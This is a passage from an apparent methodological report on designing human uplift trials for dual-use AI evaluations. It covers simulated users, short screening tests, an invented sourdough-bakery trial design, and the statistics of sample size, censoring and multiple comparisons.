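The British medical-advice trial is a reason not to assume that benchmarks or simulated users can replace human participants. Bean and colleagues found that the models did much better alone than people did when using them, and neither standard medical benchmarks nor simulated patients predicted how badly people would do. One likely reason is that a simulated patient has the whole scenario in its prompt and describes the symptoms more completely than a real person would.

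Chang and colleagues tested how well a simulated user predicts real users' results. They had GPT-4o play a person trying to answer school or college questions with a model's help, then compared its results with those of real users on the same questions. The table shows the correlation between each method's predictions and which questions people got right with a model.

| Method | People using GPT-4o | People using Llama 3.1 8B |
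|---|---|---|
| Model alone, replying with a letter | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Model alone, replying in its own words | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Simulated user | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Simulated user trained on real conversations | 0.63 | 0.65 |

Without special training, the simulated user predicted people's performance less accurately than asking the model the question directly and letting it answer freely. It rarely made the mistakes people make, so it greatly overestimated how well they would do. Training it on real conversations helped a lot, but for Llama the trained simulator predicted only slightly better than testing the model alone.

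That training used conversations about 237 questions, and the test used 159 new questions of the same kinds. Dual-use research has far fewer human conversations to train a simulator on. The logs from Zhang and colleagues' study and from Active Site's trial would be the obvious starting point because they record what novices asked when they were stuck. A simulator trained on them might still fail on a new task or with a newer model.

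### Too polite and too well informed

Two studies from 2026 used τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles customer-service requests and a model normally plays the customer. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people playing the customer in 165 tasks with 31 simulated users. The simulated customers were too cooperative. They gave complete information early, showed little real uncertainty and adapted without comment when the agent made a mistake, where a person might have objected. This made the tasks easier, and agents succeeded more often than with people. More capable models weren't reliably better at simulating customers.

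Zhou and colleagues combine six measures of similarity into an index from 0 to 100. The best simulated user scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. For a capability test, the most relevant of the six measures is how closely the agent's success rate with simulated users matches its success rate with people. With GPT-4o as the simulated user, the average error was 9.6 percentage points, not much more than the 8.1 points between groups of people. A simulated user can therefore sound unlike a person and still give a fairly good estimate of the agent's overall success rate.

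An average can hide large errors, however. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) chose 18 shopping tasks on which an agent's success rate with a simulated customer ranged from 0% to 100%. The selection made the average 50%, close to the 45.2% measured with American participants. But on the tasks where the agent always failed with the simulated customer, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people, and on those where it had succeeded 60% of the time, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time with people.

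Chance explains some of this, because Seshadri and colleagues sorted the tasks after only five simulated attempts each, and a task with a true success rate of 20% will fail all five 33% of the time. Even so, an evaluator who relied on the simulation would have wrongly concluded that the agent could not do some tasks. The choice of simulator also affects the measured success rate. When the researchers changed only the model that played the customer, the same agent's success rate on the full set of shopping tasks ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%.

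A novice biologist is probably harder to simulate than a customer. A customer knows what she ordered and what she wants, but a novice may not know which details of a failed experiment are important. A model playing the novice has been trained on a great deal of biology, and the effects of that training are hard to suppress. It may therefore mention a crucial detail that a real novice might leave out.

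Simulated users also make it harder to measure uplift, which requires a fair comparison between users with and without help. *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) argues that such comparisons can be confounded, meaning that the users differ in more than whether they have help. In a real trial, random assignment makes the two groups similar on average. But if a prompt says that a simulated novice has an expert AI assistant, the model may also play someone more confident or better educated. The measured difference would then combine the effect of the assistant with the effect of the different character.

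Researchers usually defend simulations by showing that they match some existing human results. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes several versions of this approach, such as comparing the effects found in simulated and real experiments. A good match is evidence that simulations are accurate for similar experiments, but it is much weaker evidence that they are accurate for a novice spending weeks on a biology project, because there are hardly any human results of that kind to match.

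### Using short tests to decide which models need long ones

Short tests are most useful as the first stage of a longer process. Evaluators run a short benchmark on every model and stop testing those with low scores. They run the rest as agents on harder tasks, with enough tokens and tools to do well. People then work with the models that still look capable, first in sessions of a few hours and finally in a long trial.

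This works because, as with WMDP, a low score is better evidence of safety than a high score is of danger. Dalal and colleagues call today's multiple-choice biology benchmarks "rule-out" tests for this reason. They give a human uplift study as an example of a "rule-in" test, which would give good evidence of danger if a model passed it.

Suppose 20 out of every 100 models would give novices dangerous help. A short test flags 19 of those 20 for further testing, but also flags 40 of the 80 harmless models. The table compares this test with two flawed versions. One uses weak elicitation and flags only 12 of the 20 dangerous models. The other is saturated, so every model passes. All the figures are invented.

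| Short test | Models cleared | Dangerous share of those cleared | Models flagged | Dangerous share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working well | 41 | 2% | 59 | 32% |
| Weak elicitation | 48 | 17% | 52 | 23% |
| Saturated | 0 | – | 100 | 20% |

Weak elicitation is the more dangerous failure, because it clears models that should have gone on to the next stage. The cause can be as mundane as a low token limit or an answer format that leaves no room to reason. In Chang and colleagues' study, scores from letter-only answers differed from real users' accuracy by an average of 21 percentage points. Letting the models answer in their own words cut the difference to 10 points, at almost no extra cost.

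Refusals can also make a capable model look weak. In RAND's study of biological software, refusals and content filters blocked most attempts by Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on the virus-related tasks. If the researchers had counted those attempts as failures, two of the models they expected to be strongest would have ranked near the bottom. Developers can avoid this by testing a version without safeguards, but outside researchers often lack access to one.

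Testing a model alone, even with good elicitation, can miss what people add. In ChatBench, people using Llama 3.1 8B, the weaker of the two models, did better than the model alone on 44% of questions and worse on 39%. People using GPT-4o did better than the model alone on only 15%. A weak model's solo score is therefore more likely to understate what its users can achieve, which matters because weak models are the ones a first stage of testing clears. However, some ChatBench users already knew the answers, and novices facing a hard biology problem would be less likely to.

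A high score can mislead if the test covers the wrong part of the task. In Amazon's planning study, for instance, expert-level help was as common in the chemical field as in the radiological one, but only the radiological plans showed uplift. An agent can also write perfect code for a laboratory robot and still not help someone who has to grow cells by hand.

Using short tests to decide which models need long trials could save a lot of money. Liu and colleagues paid their biologists $200 per task, or roughly $7,000 in total, while Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million. If a developer released ten models a year and short tests showed that four of them didn't need a long trial, it would save about $7.6 million. But the strongest new models pass many of the existing short tests, so this approach saves the least on the models that raise the most concern. For those, a developer might as well skip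 the easy benchmark and start with hard agent tasks.

While a flagged model is undergoing a long trial, a developer that controls access can release it with strong safeguards and relax them if the trial shows little uplift, though the safeguards would block some legitimate research in the meantime. In the invented example, 40 of the 59 flagged models would be restricted unnecessarily. A developer that lets people download its models doesn't have this option, so it would have to finish the long trial before release or accept the risk of skipping it.

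## How should an evaluation be designed to capture iteration?

Long human trials are too slow and expensive to repeat whenever something goes wrong, so researchers have to prevent most faults at the design stage. A trial that captures iteration needs a task with feedback, groups given different amounts of time, and scores taken during the trial as well as at the end.

Much of the practical advice comes from two papers. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running human uplift studies, only one of whom worked at an AI company. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* adapts practices from fields such as medicine and economics into 33 guidelines, though it acknowledges that nobody has yet checked whether following them improves AI trials. It also explains that STREAM, a 2025 standard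 for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, is of limited use here because it covers benchmarks and explicitly excludes randomised trials.

A simulated version of the sourdough bakery is enough to show how the parts of a trial fit together. The protocol and all its figures are invented.

### Whom do the participants represent?

A safety team needs to describe the person it is worried about more precisely than "novice", by specifying how much time, money and equipment that person has and whether anyone is helping. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) does this for one kind of outside attacker, equivalent to about ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an operation. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, suggests three profiles of non-state actors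 for chemical and biological misuse: an organised violent group, an individual with advanced scientific training, and a lone actor or small group with little expertise.

Without a description like this, people can assume the result applies to whichever attacker they had in mind. Even with one, participants are only stand-ins, because researchers can't recruit real attackers, and volunteers have different motives.

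The bakery trial represents an adult who has used a chatbot but never made bread with yeast, and who works alone for up to two days. The researchers first test each person's baking knowledge and chatbot skill. They then randomly assign people to groups within bands of similar skill, as the 33 guidelines recommend, so that one group doesn't end up with most of the experienced chatbot users.

### A task with feedback

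Because extra time helps little without feedback, participants need a way to test their attempts.

The simulated bakery has four hidden faults. The kitchen is cold, the new flour absorbs less water, the oven runs cooler than its display shows, and the starter isn't fed often enough. Participants again get the baker's email, logs and photographs. They write a baking schedule and test it in the simulation, which returns a photograph of the loaf, along with its height and weight, after ten minutes. The results vary a little at random, as real loaves do. Participants who fix only the dough will still get a dense loaf because the oven is too cool, so most people will need several rounds.

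The ten-minute wait prevents people from trying hundreds of schedules without understanding any of them. A trial should roughly match the delay and cost of feedback in the field it represents. Instant results would suit many programming tasks but would make cell culture look far too easy.

Researchers can check much of this before recruiting anyone. If a model usually produces a working schedule from the complete file in a single reply, the task is too easy to measure iteration. One of the people Paskov and colleagues interviewed also suggested using agents as pilot participants. An agent might read the simulation's hidden settings, for example, and the researchers could then block access to them. Researchers still need to pilot the task with people to find out which instructions confuse novices.

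### Time limits, stopping and checkpoints

Some participants get one hour and others get eight, split into two four-hour sessions on separate days. Everyone knows their time limit from the start, because someone with one hour should work differently from someone with eight.

If people can leave when they feel finished, later averages may change just because different people are still working. In the bakery trial, a participant can declare herself finished but can start again at any point before the deadline. Her chosen schedule counts at every later checkpoint. This doesn't require any guesswork about missing data, since a schedule she stopped changing after three hours is still her schedule after eight. The researchers also record when she first said she was finished, which shows whether models make people stop too soon. (The stopping rules in the 33 guidelines concern something else, namely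 when researchers should pause or end data collection.)

Checkpoints that require a three-minute form every half hour would take up 48 minutes of an eight-hour trial, and filling in the form might prompt participants to reconsider their work. The simulation therefore automatically saves each participant's chosen schedule at 15, 30 and 60 minutes, and then every hour. Participants rate their confidence only after one hour, after four hours and at the end.

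A program later tests every saved schedule on ten new loaves and passes it if at least nine are good. A schedule that works half the time would have a 50% chance of passing a one-loaf test, but only about a 1% chance of passing this one. Participants never see these scores, because the scores would give them extra feedback.

The main outcome, chosen in advance, is whether the final schedule passes. The researchers also count how many of the four faults each participant fixes, to capture partial progress even if few finish.

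### Training and incentives

People vary a lot in how well they use chatbots, and they improve with practice. The AI company employee whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed expected little uplift for someone who had never used generative AI, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning about it. Another interviewee complained that studies often confuse how well people use models now with how well they will use them a few years after a release. Later use is particularly important for models that people can download.

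Everyone in the bakery trial gets two hours of training before the researchers assign groups. Participants use the example of an ailing houseplant to practise describing a problem fully, sharing photographs, questioning a confident answer and starting a new chat when the old one goes wrong. The control group needs the same training because some of these lessons help with any troubleshooting. If only the model groups received it, its benefits would count as uplift from the model. The researchers could also give a randomly chosen half of the model groups several more days of practice to estimate how well people might do in a few years.

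Participants receive hourly pay and a $200 bonus if their final schedule passes. Without the bonus, someone whose first five loaves fail has little reason to keep trying, and the eight-hour groups might do only two hours of real work. But Paskov and colleagues point out that a strong incentive can tempt the control group to cheat.

### Which models, with which safeguards?

Giving participants several models is realistic, but the results can't show which one helped. A developer deciding whether to release a particular model should therefore give participants only that model, as the bakery trial does, and could add a group with several models to represent wider use.

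Whether to test a model with its safeguards also depends on the question. Testing without them shows what the model's capabilities would allow, while testing the public version shows what an ordinary user could get. *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* generally includes both versions in its definition of the model whose risks a developer must assess. In a dual-use trial, the main groups could use the version without safeguards and an extra group could use the public version. The difference in their results would estimate how much the safeguards reduce uplift. The bakery trial can't measure this because models don't refuse questions about baking.

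The control group also needs a clear definition. NIST recommends comparing a new model with the tools attackers already have, including existing models. That is reasonable for a single release decision, but it can hide a gradual rise in risk, which one of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees called a "boiling frog" problem. If each of five successive models adds 4 percentage points to novices' success rate, each comparison with the previous model shows only a small increase, although the total rise is 20 points. Comparison with a control group without AI shows the total. A developer can then add a group with the best model already available to the public.

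### Keeping AI out of the control group

A patient in a drug trial usually can't buy the experimental drug, but anyone in an AI trial can open a chatbot.

Participants in the bakery trial work in supervised rooms on the same kind of laptop, with their phones in lockers. A filter blocks chatbots and removes AI summaries from search results. The control group's screen has a notepad where the model groups have a chat window. This follows a guideline to keep the two interfaces as similar as possible, so that a better screen layout doesn't count as uplift. The groups work in separate rooms, and each participant gets one of several bakeries with different faults, which makes tips from other participants less useful.

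The night between the two sessions is harder to control. Participants can't take files home, but they could describe the problem to a chatbot from memory. At the end of the trial, the researchers let participants admit to using AI without losing any pay.

It isn't obvious how to handle control participants who admit using a chatbot. Some of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees favour removing their data, while the 33 guidelines keep everyone in their assigned group for the main analysis. Suppose 20 of 100 people in the control group use a chatbot and 12 of them succeed, but only 8 would have succeeded without it. Of the other 80, 16 succeed. Without chatbots, the control group's success rate would have been 24%. Keeping everyone gives 28%, which makes uplift look too small. Removing the 20 gives 20%, which makes uplift look too large, because the people who used a chatbot were more capable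 than the rest. The bakery trial keeps everyone for its main result and also reports the result with those people removed.

### Logs and blinded grading

The final score doesn't show whether a failure came from the model or from how the participant used it. Training participants better could help with poor use, while a newer model might give better advice.

The bakery trial therefore records every message, search, test loaf and change to the schedule, with the time of each. Before the trial starts, the researchers write down how they will recognise each kind of failure in the logs. They also measure active and idle time, because having a model may make people work harder or give up sooner. They interview people afterwards, because asking them to think aloud during the trial could change how they work.

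Logs can't show that heavier use of a model caused better results, so the estimates of uplift come only from the randomised comparisons between groups.

A program scores the baking schedules, so grading can't favour either group. For written plans, which need more protection against bias, the guidelines recommend removing identifying details, shuffling the submissions and using graders who have no other role in the study. They also suggest a minimum level of agreement between graders, such as 0.70 on a scale where 1 is perfect. AI-written text can still be recognisable from its style, so it helps if everyone fills in a form with short, fixed fields. To check the blinding, graders can guess which group each plan came from. If they guess correctly much more often than chance, the blinding may have failed, although they may just be assuming that the better plans came from people with a model.

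### Handling sensitive results

A trial about dangerous biology can't publish everything, as the 33 guidelines recommend and as the bakery trial could, because the best answers and the logs of how participants reached them may themselves be harmful. A successful trial may also teach participants something dangerous, so researchers should vet them and keep tasks separate where possible.

Secrecy can hide basic facts that readers need. One interviewee told Paskov and colleagues that system cards often don't make clear whether participants had a day or a week. Developers should normally publish the length of a session, the number of people and the control group's tools, because these details reveal nothing dangerous. Paskov and colleagues suggest giving different readers different levels of detail, with advice from independent experts on what is safe to release.

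Researchers should also register their plan before collecting data, so that they can't choose a more convenient outcome later. Vaccaro and colleagues propose that government AI institutes review such plans and hold them in secure registries. Trusted outsiders could then check that the researchers kept to the plan without its sensitive parts being published.

Developers who sign the EU's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI agree to keep detailed descriptions of their evaluations for at least ten years after a model's release and to give them to regulators on request. The code isn't legally binding, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, but developers can use it to show that they meet their legal duties.

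### Crossing model access with time

Researchers have to vary both time and the model to separate their effects. The bakery trial randomly assigns people to six groups.

| Group | Day one | Day two | Final success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour, no model | 1 hour without | – | 4% |
| One hour, model | 1 hour with | – | 20% |
| Eight hours, no model | 4 hours without | 4 hours without | 30% |
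| Late model | 4 hours without | 4 hours with | 45% |
| Early model | 4 hours with | 4 hours without | 42% |
| Eight hours, model | 4 hours with | 4 hours with | 60% |

People in the four longer groups do not learn until the morning of day two whether they will have a model that day. If they knew in advance, those expecting a model might put off the difficult work.

The researchers also test the same model without people, in three ways:

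- **Single reply (10% success):** The model gets the complete file and writes one schedule, with no chance to test it.
- **Standalone model on a matched budget (50%):** A program sends the model the file, runs its test loaves and returns the results. Each run gets the same number of tokens and test loaves as a randomly chosen participant in the "eight hours, model" group used.
- **Agent (85%):** The model can also write programs to analyse the logs. It gets up to 50 million tokens and 48 test loaves, the most a person could fit into eight hours.

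The agent gets a larger budget to test what the model can do with strong elicitation. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the EU code asks for elicitation that matches both the abilities of likely misusers and the model's expected use. If likely misusers would direct agents themselves, the trial should also include a group of people who do so.

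### What does each comparison identify?

| Comparison | Result | What it identifies |
|---|---|---|
| One hour with a model and one hour without | 20% − 4% = 16 points | Uplift in a short session |
| Eight hours with a model and eight without | 60% − 30% = 30 points | Uplift in a long session |
| Long-session uplift and short-session uplift | 30 − 16 = 14 points | How much extra time changes uplift |
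| Late model and eight hours without | 45% − 30% = 15 points | What a model adds to revision |
| Early model and eight hours without | 42% − 30% = 12 points | How much benefit remains after access ends |
| Eight hours with a model and the matched standalone model | 60% − 50% = 10 points | What people add to the model |
| Matched standalone model and single reply | 50% − 10% = 40 points | What feedback and retries add to the model alone |
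| Agent and matched standalone model | 85% − 50% = 35 points | What tools and a larger budget add together |

The 14-point increase in uplift is the most direct evidence about iteration. A study with only the eight-hour groups would measure the 30-point uplift but not how much of it an hour with the model would have produced. Whether the model's benefit grows with time also depends on the measure, because uplift rises from 16 to 30 points while the ratio falls from 5 (20 ÷ 4) to 2 (60 ÷ 30). Researchers therefore have to choose their main measure before they see the data.

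The one-hour checkpoint in the longer groups isn't a good substitute for the one-hour groups, because people with more time may spend the first hour reading. If only 12% of those with eight hours and a model had a working schedule after one hour, compared with 20% of those with a model and only one hour, using the checkpoint would understate the model's usefulness in short sessions.

The eight-hour group without a model provides a comparison for revised work, which Amazon's planning study lacked. If both this group and the late-model group have an 18% success rate after day one, extra time and a fresh look probably account for 12 points of the late-model group's 27-point rise, and the model accounts for the other 15.

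The early-model group matters for safeguards. If people keep most of their advantage after losing the model, banning an account on the second day may come too late, but a ban could still stop the project if the advantage disappears.

Giving the standalone model an equal budget allows a fair test for synergy. This example shows synergy because people with the model succeed more often than people alone or the model alone.

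Some factors still vary together in this design. The longer groups have more test loaves and a night's sleep as well as more hours. Another group could have eight hours but only six test loaves, the maximum for a one-hour group, to show whether thinking time or feedback matters more. The agent comparison also adds tools and a larger budget at the same time, but an extra agent run on the matched budget would separate their effects with little extra work.

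### Should the model version stay fixed?

AI companies sometimes change a model, its tools or its safety filters without announcing it. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees saw the same model start refusing more requests while the team was planning a trial, and the team could no longer get the earlier version.

An unnoticed model update could ruin the bakery trial's main comparison. Suppose the researchers test all the one-hour groups in March and all the eight-hour groups in May, and the model improves in April. The eight-hour group with a model would have both more time and a better model, and the researchers couldn't tell which had raised the uplift. They can reduce this risk by including every group in each week's batch of participants. The standalone tests also have to use the same model version, even though some can't start until people have finished because their budgets must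 match.

The best argument for allowing updates is that someone who spends months on a project will switch to better models as they come out, and that a result for a fixed version may be out of date before publication. Paskov and colleagues note that a trial can still be valid if an update reaches everyone at the same time, but it then measures the effect of access to a changing service.

A fixed model version is clearly better for a trial that lasts two days or informs a decision about one model. In a trial lasting months, the main groups could keep the fixed version while an extra group always gets the newest one. The developer would have to keep the fixed version running and confirm that its filters and tools haven't changed.

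### How far can a harmless task stand in for a dangerous one?

The bakery trial gives up a lot of realism for control. Nobody can ask a friend, buy better equipment or spend a week reading, although a real user could do all three. A more natural trial would allow those things, but it would also make it easier for the control group to use AI and for participants to share answers. Researchers could run the simulation as the main trial and follow it with a smaller one in which people bake real bread at home for a month. If the model helped in the simulation but not at home, the difference would suggest which practical obstacles to study next.

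A bigger limitation is that troubleshooting a sourdough starter requires almost none of the specialist knowledge needed to troubleshoot a cell culture, although both involve living material and unclear symptoms. NIST advises using distantly related tasks only where large errors are acceptable. The bakery trial is therefore a good test of the method but poor evidence about biological risk. Active Site's harmless virus was a much closer substitute because producing it required many of the same techniques.

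Vaccaro and colleagues suggest measuring how well a harmless task stands in for a dangerous one. Experts would rate both tasks on features such as complexity, expertise and materials, and a formula would turn the ratings into a similarity score. Researchers would then check whether uplift on one task predicts uplift on similar ones. Since they can't run the dangerous task, they would have to check this on pairs of safe tasks and assume the relationship also holds between safe and dangerous ones.

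The idea is promising, but the paper's worked example shows how much data it still needs. Under the example's illustrative settings, a similarity score of 0.78 gives the harmless task an 88% chance of being a valid substitute, but a score of zero would still give it a 68% chance. The standard for validity is also low, requiring a correlation of only 0.25 between uplift on the two tasks. At that level, uplift on the harmless task would explain about 6% of the variation in uplift on the dangerous one.

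## How many participants are needed, and how should progress over time be analysed?

Even a well-designed trial can miss a real effect if too few people take part. Statistical power is the chance that a trial will find a statistically significant difference when the true effect has a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80% power and use a two-sided 5% test, which would give a significant result, in either direction, 5% of the time if the model had no effect.

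### Detecting a rise from 6% to 12%

Suppose 6% of people complete a task without a model and 12% complete it with one. The usual normal approximation gives the number of people needed in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, 1.96 comes from the two-sided 5% test, and 0.84 comes from the 80% power. The required sample size is 7.84 × (0.0564 + 0.1056) / 0.0036, or about 350 people per group.

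Active Site's laboratory trial had about 76 participants per group. If the success rate without the model is 6%, a trial of that size would detect a doubling only about 25% of the time. (Active Site's own figure of 36% is for a one-sided test.) The trial would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the model raised the success rate to roughly 21%.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports that the trial's designers assumed 58.5% of the control group would manage cloning and 42% would produce the virus, but only 18% and 12% did. Their assumption for cell culture, 53%, was almost right. A pilot therefore has to include the hardest steps, because success on the whole sequence depends mostly on them.

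The table shows how many people each group needs for 80% power when a model doubles the success rate.

| Rise in success rate | Two-sided 5% test | One-sided 5% test | Two-sided 0.5% test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 2% | 2,320 | 1,820 | 3,930 |
| 6% to 12% | 350 | 280 | 600 |
| 20% to 40% | 80 | 60 | 130 |

A one-sided test needs fewer people, but it can't show that a model makes people perform worse. Dropouts increase the number of people needed. In Active Site's trial, 25 people left early or missed too many sessions, and the main analysis counted them as failures. If the same share of each group (16%) dropped out and were counted as failures in the 6% to 12% example, the rates would fall to about 5% and 10%, and each group would need about 430 people.

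Few human uplift studies are this large. The 16 that Paskov and colleagues discussed with interviewees ranged from under 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. Cost is one obstacle, since a trial with 700 people would come to about $8.7 million at Active Site's cost per participant.

A study with many participants can also have small groups. Gupta and colleagues divided their 527 planners among 12 groups, most with about 45 people. Comparing one group of 45 with the roughly 90 people who planned without the model on the first day would reliably detect a gap of about half a standard deviation or more (the standard deviation measures how widely individual scores vary). *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* advises planning for a smaller gap, 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations, when nobody knows the likely effect. Detecting a gap of that size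 takes roughly 100 to 175 people per group.

### What does a null result mean?

A non-significant result may mean the model has little effect or the trial was too small to detect one. The confidence interval helps distinguish the two. If 6% of participants succeed in each of two groups of 76, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −7.6 to +7.6 percentage points, which rules out a 10-point rise but not a 5-point one.

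A developer that wants to show a model is safe should therefore decide in advance how large a rise it could tolerate, then test whether the data rule out anything larger. This is a one-sided version of an equivalence test, which the 33 guidelines suggest for cases where researchers expect little or no effect. If the model has no effect and 6% succeed in both groups, a trial needs about 280 people per group for an 80% chance of ruling out a 5-percentage-point rise.

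The guidelines also recommend a stricter significance threshold of 0.5% for new claims about AI's effects, because early studies set precedents for the field. That threshold is sensible for claiming an effect, but it would be a poor rule for clearing a model. With 76 people per group, a trial using it would detect a rise from 6% to 12% only about 7% of the time. Missing an effect in a safety trial may lead to the release of a dangerous model, which is worse than the unnecessary follow-up that a false alarm may cause.

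### Why it takes more people to show that time changes uplift

Uplift in the invented bakery trial was 16 points in one hour and 30 points in eight hours. Detecting the 30-point uplift takes about 40 people in each of two groups, or 80 in total. Showing that uplift differs between short and long sessions takes about 260 people in each of four groups, or 1,040 in total.

This comparison needs more people because it combines the uncertainty in four success rates, and because the difference of 14 points is less than half the long-session uplift. The guidelines' rule of thumb is about four times the usual sample for such comparisons, but it assumes the difference in uplift is as large as the uplift itself. Many trials could recruit enough participants to measure uplift after a long session, but not enough to show that the extra hours increased it.

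### Why 400 answers can be worth only 138

Giving each person more tasks doesn't fully make up for a shortage of people, because answers from the same person aren't independent. Someone who is good with chatbots will tend to do well on all the tasks.

The design effect measures how much information this costs:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

If each person does m tasks and the correlation between two answers from the same person is ρ, the design effect is 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Suppose each group has 20 people who do 20 tasks each, with a correlation of 0.1. The design effect is then 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, so each group's 400 answers contain as much information as about 138 independent ones. An analysis that treated all 400 as independent would find a significant effect about 25% of the time, instead of the intended 5%, even if the model made no difference.

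Adding participants helps much more than adding tasks. If the same 20 people did 200 tasks each, their 4,000 answers would provide as much information as about 191 independent answers. If 40 people did 20 tasks each, their 800 answers would provide as much as about 276.

Even with thousands of participants, a trial that uses only three tasks can't show whether a model would help as much with a fourth.

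### When each person works with and without a model

In some studies, every participant works both with and without a model. In *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026), a study of fixing security flaws in software, each participant repairs two programs by hand and two with a model's help. Every program appears in both conditions across the group, so neither condition gets only the easy ones.

Because this design removes differences in general ability, what matters is how much the model's effect varies between people. If it greatly helps some and does nothing for others, the average depends heavily on who took part. The standard error, which measures the uncertainty in the average gain, is approximately

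√[(τ² + 2σ² / k) / n]

where τ is the standard deviation of the true gain between people, σ is the chance variation in a single answer, k is the number of tasks per condition and n is the number of people.

Suppose ten people each do 20 tasks with a model and 20 without, roughly the average for the ten people who did most of the work in Zhang and colleagues' study. With σ at 0.4, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points if the model helps everyone equally. If the true gain varies between people with a standard deviation of 15 points, the margin grows to 12. Giving each person unlimited tasks would reduce it only to about 9, and doubling the number of people instead would reduce it slightly more.

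Zhang and colleagues analyse participants' notes with a model that lets the effect vary between people, but they don't make clear whether they allowed for the same variation when estimating the headline odds ratio of 4.16. If they didn't, its confidence interval is probably too narrow.

Participants who work both with and without a model may also use what it taught them in later tasks without it, which would make the measured uplift too small. Varying the order across participants lets researchers check for this carry-over but doesn't remove it.

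### Analysing checkpoint scores

A person's scores at successive checkpoints are correlated. Researchers who test each checkpoint separately and report the largest gap will exaggerate the effect. They can instead choose one checkpoint in advance, compare each person's average across all checkpoints, or fit a curve that allows for differences between people.

Averaging scores over time can show a benefit that the final score misses. If 60% of each group have a working schedule after eight hours, but most of the successful participants with a model had theirs by hour two and those without a model took longer, the final scores are equal but the group with the model has a higher average. Early benefits and later harm from a model can cancel out in the average, so researchers should also publish the whole curve.

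### Time to completion

Some participants will not have finished when the trial ends. If the trial lasts eight hours, their completion times are known only to be more than eight hours, and statisticians call such times censored. Recording them as exactly eight hours would make these participants look faster than they were, and leaving them out would discard their failures to finish in time.

The Kaplan–Meier method uses each participant's data for as long as they are in the trial. Suppose two of ten people finish at hour two, one goes home ill at hour three, and another finishes at hour five. After hour two, 80% have not finished. Seven people are still working just before hour five and six just after, so the unfinished share falls to 0.8 × 6/7, or 69%, which gives an estimated completion rate of 31%. Counting the ill participant as a failure would give 30%, and excluding her would give 33%.

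Censoring dropouts assumes that they would have done as well as the people who stayed. If people leave because they are failing, this overestimates success. Active Site used censoring to analyse time but counted dropouts as failures in its main analysis, which avoids this assumption.

Comparing speed only among people who finish can reverse the result. In this invented example, each group has ten people and an eight-hour limit:

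| Group | Finishing times in hours | Average among finishers | Average with unfinished people counted as 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a model | 3, 4, 5 | 4.0 | 6.8 |
| With a model | 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 7 | 4.8 | 6.1 |

Among participants who finished, those with the model seem slower because three more of them finished, all late. Random assignment makes the full groups comparable, but not the finishers, because the model affects who finishes. The speed ratios that Aguirre and colleagues report for cyber novices have this weakness.

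The last column is the restricted mean time, the average time people take to finish, counted only up to a fixed limit. Here eight hours is the right value for people who don't finish, because the measure stops counting there. The measure includes everyone, but it can't distinguish a model that makes people faster from one that helps more of them finish, and its value depends on the limit.

Researchers also have to decide when to start timing each task. Active Site's participants worked on several tasks in parallel, and the RNA task didn't open until session 23, so the researchers treated completion times as a measure of overall efficiency rather than speed on each task.

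### Steps reached

Active Site used ordinal regression to compare how far participants got. This method uses only the order of the steps, so researchers don't have to assume that moving from step two to step three is as much progress as moving from step nine to step ten.

The version Active Site used assumes that access to a model multiplies the odds of getting past every step by the same amount. That assumption is doubtful for cloning, where people with models were ahead until the last step and then fell behind. A single odds ratio above 1 can't show that reversal, so the completion rate for each step should appear beside it.

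### Remedies for floor effects

When nearly everyone fails, even a large relative effect can go unnoticed. On one coding task in Zhang and colleagues' study, all 15 participants scored zero. If eight of them had access to models and each had a 30% chance of success, all eight would still fail about 6% of the time. The harder challenges in RAND's cyber trial had the same problem.

The best remedy for low success rates is to run a pilot and then use a range of tasks, some easy enough for part of the control group to complete. However, a model may help with the easy tasks but not with the one that limits real attackers. Giving participants more time or recruiting more skilled ones can also raise success rates, but the results then apply to a different kind of person.

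Researchers should also make sure that failing an early step doesn't keep people from attempting the rest. Active Site at first required accurate pipetting before any other task. Too few people passed, so it introduced an easier standard on the second day, and it later let people who still hadn't met that standard continue after ten days.

Partial credit is another remedy, but it can reward work that would never succeed. *Helpful or Harmful?* guards against this with hidden tests. Participants can run the visible tests as often as they like, but the hidden ones run once, on the final submission, and can expose a repair that only appears to work. Another safeguard is to report partial credit beside the success rate.

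### Multiple comparisons and pre-registration

If a model has no effect and researchers run 20 independent tests at the 5% level, they have a 64% chance of at least one false positive. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. This protects strongly against false positives but makes real effects harder to detect.

The Benjamini–Hochberg method, which Zhang and colleagues used for participants' notes, is less strict than Bonferroni. It limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. With five tests, it compares the smallest P value with 0.01, the next with 0.02, and so on up to 0.05. It then counts as significant every result up to the last one at or below its threshold. If the P values are 0.005, 0.015, 0.025, 0.035 and 0.30, four results are significant under this method and one under Bonferroni.

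Active Site did not correct its results for the number of tasks tested, on the grounds that each task measures a different skill. That is reasonable if each result is used to draw a separate conclusion about its own task, but not if someone searches all the results for any sign of uplift. In a safety trial, uncorrected results can still justify further investigation, as long as the researchers report how many tests they ran.

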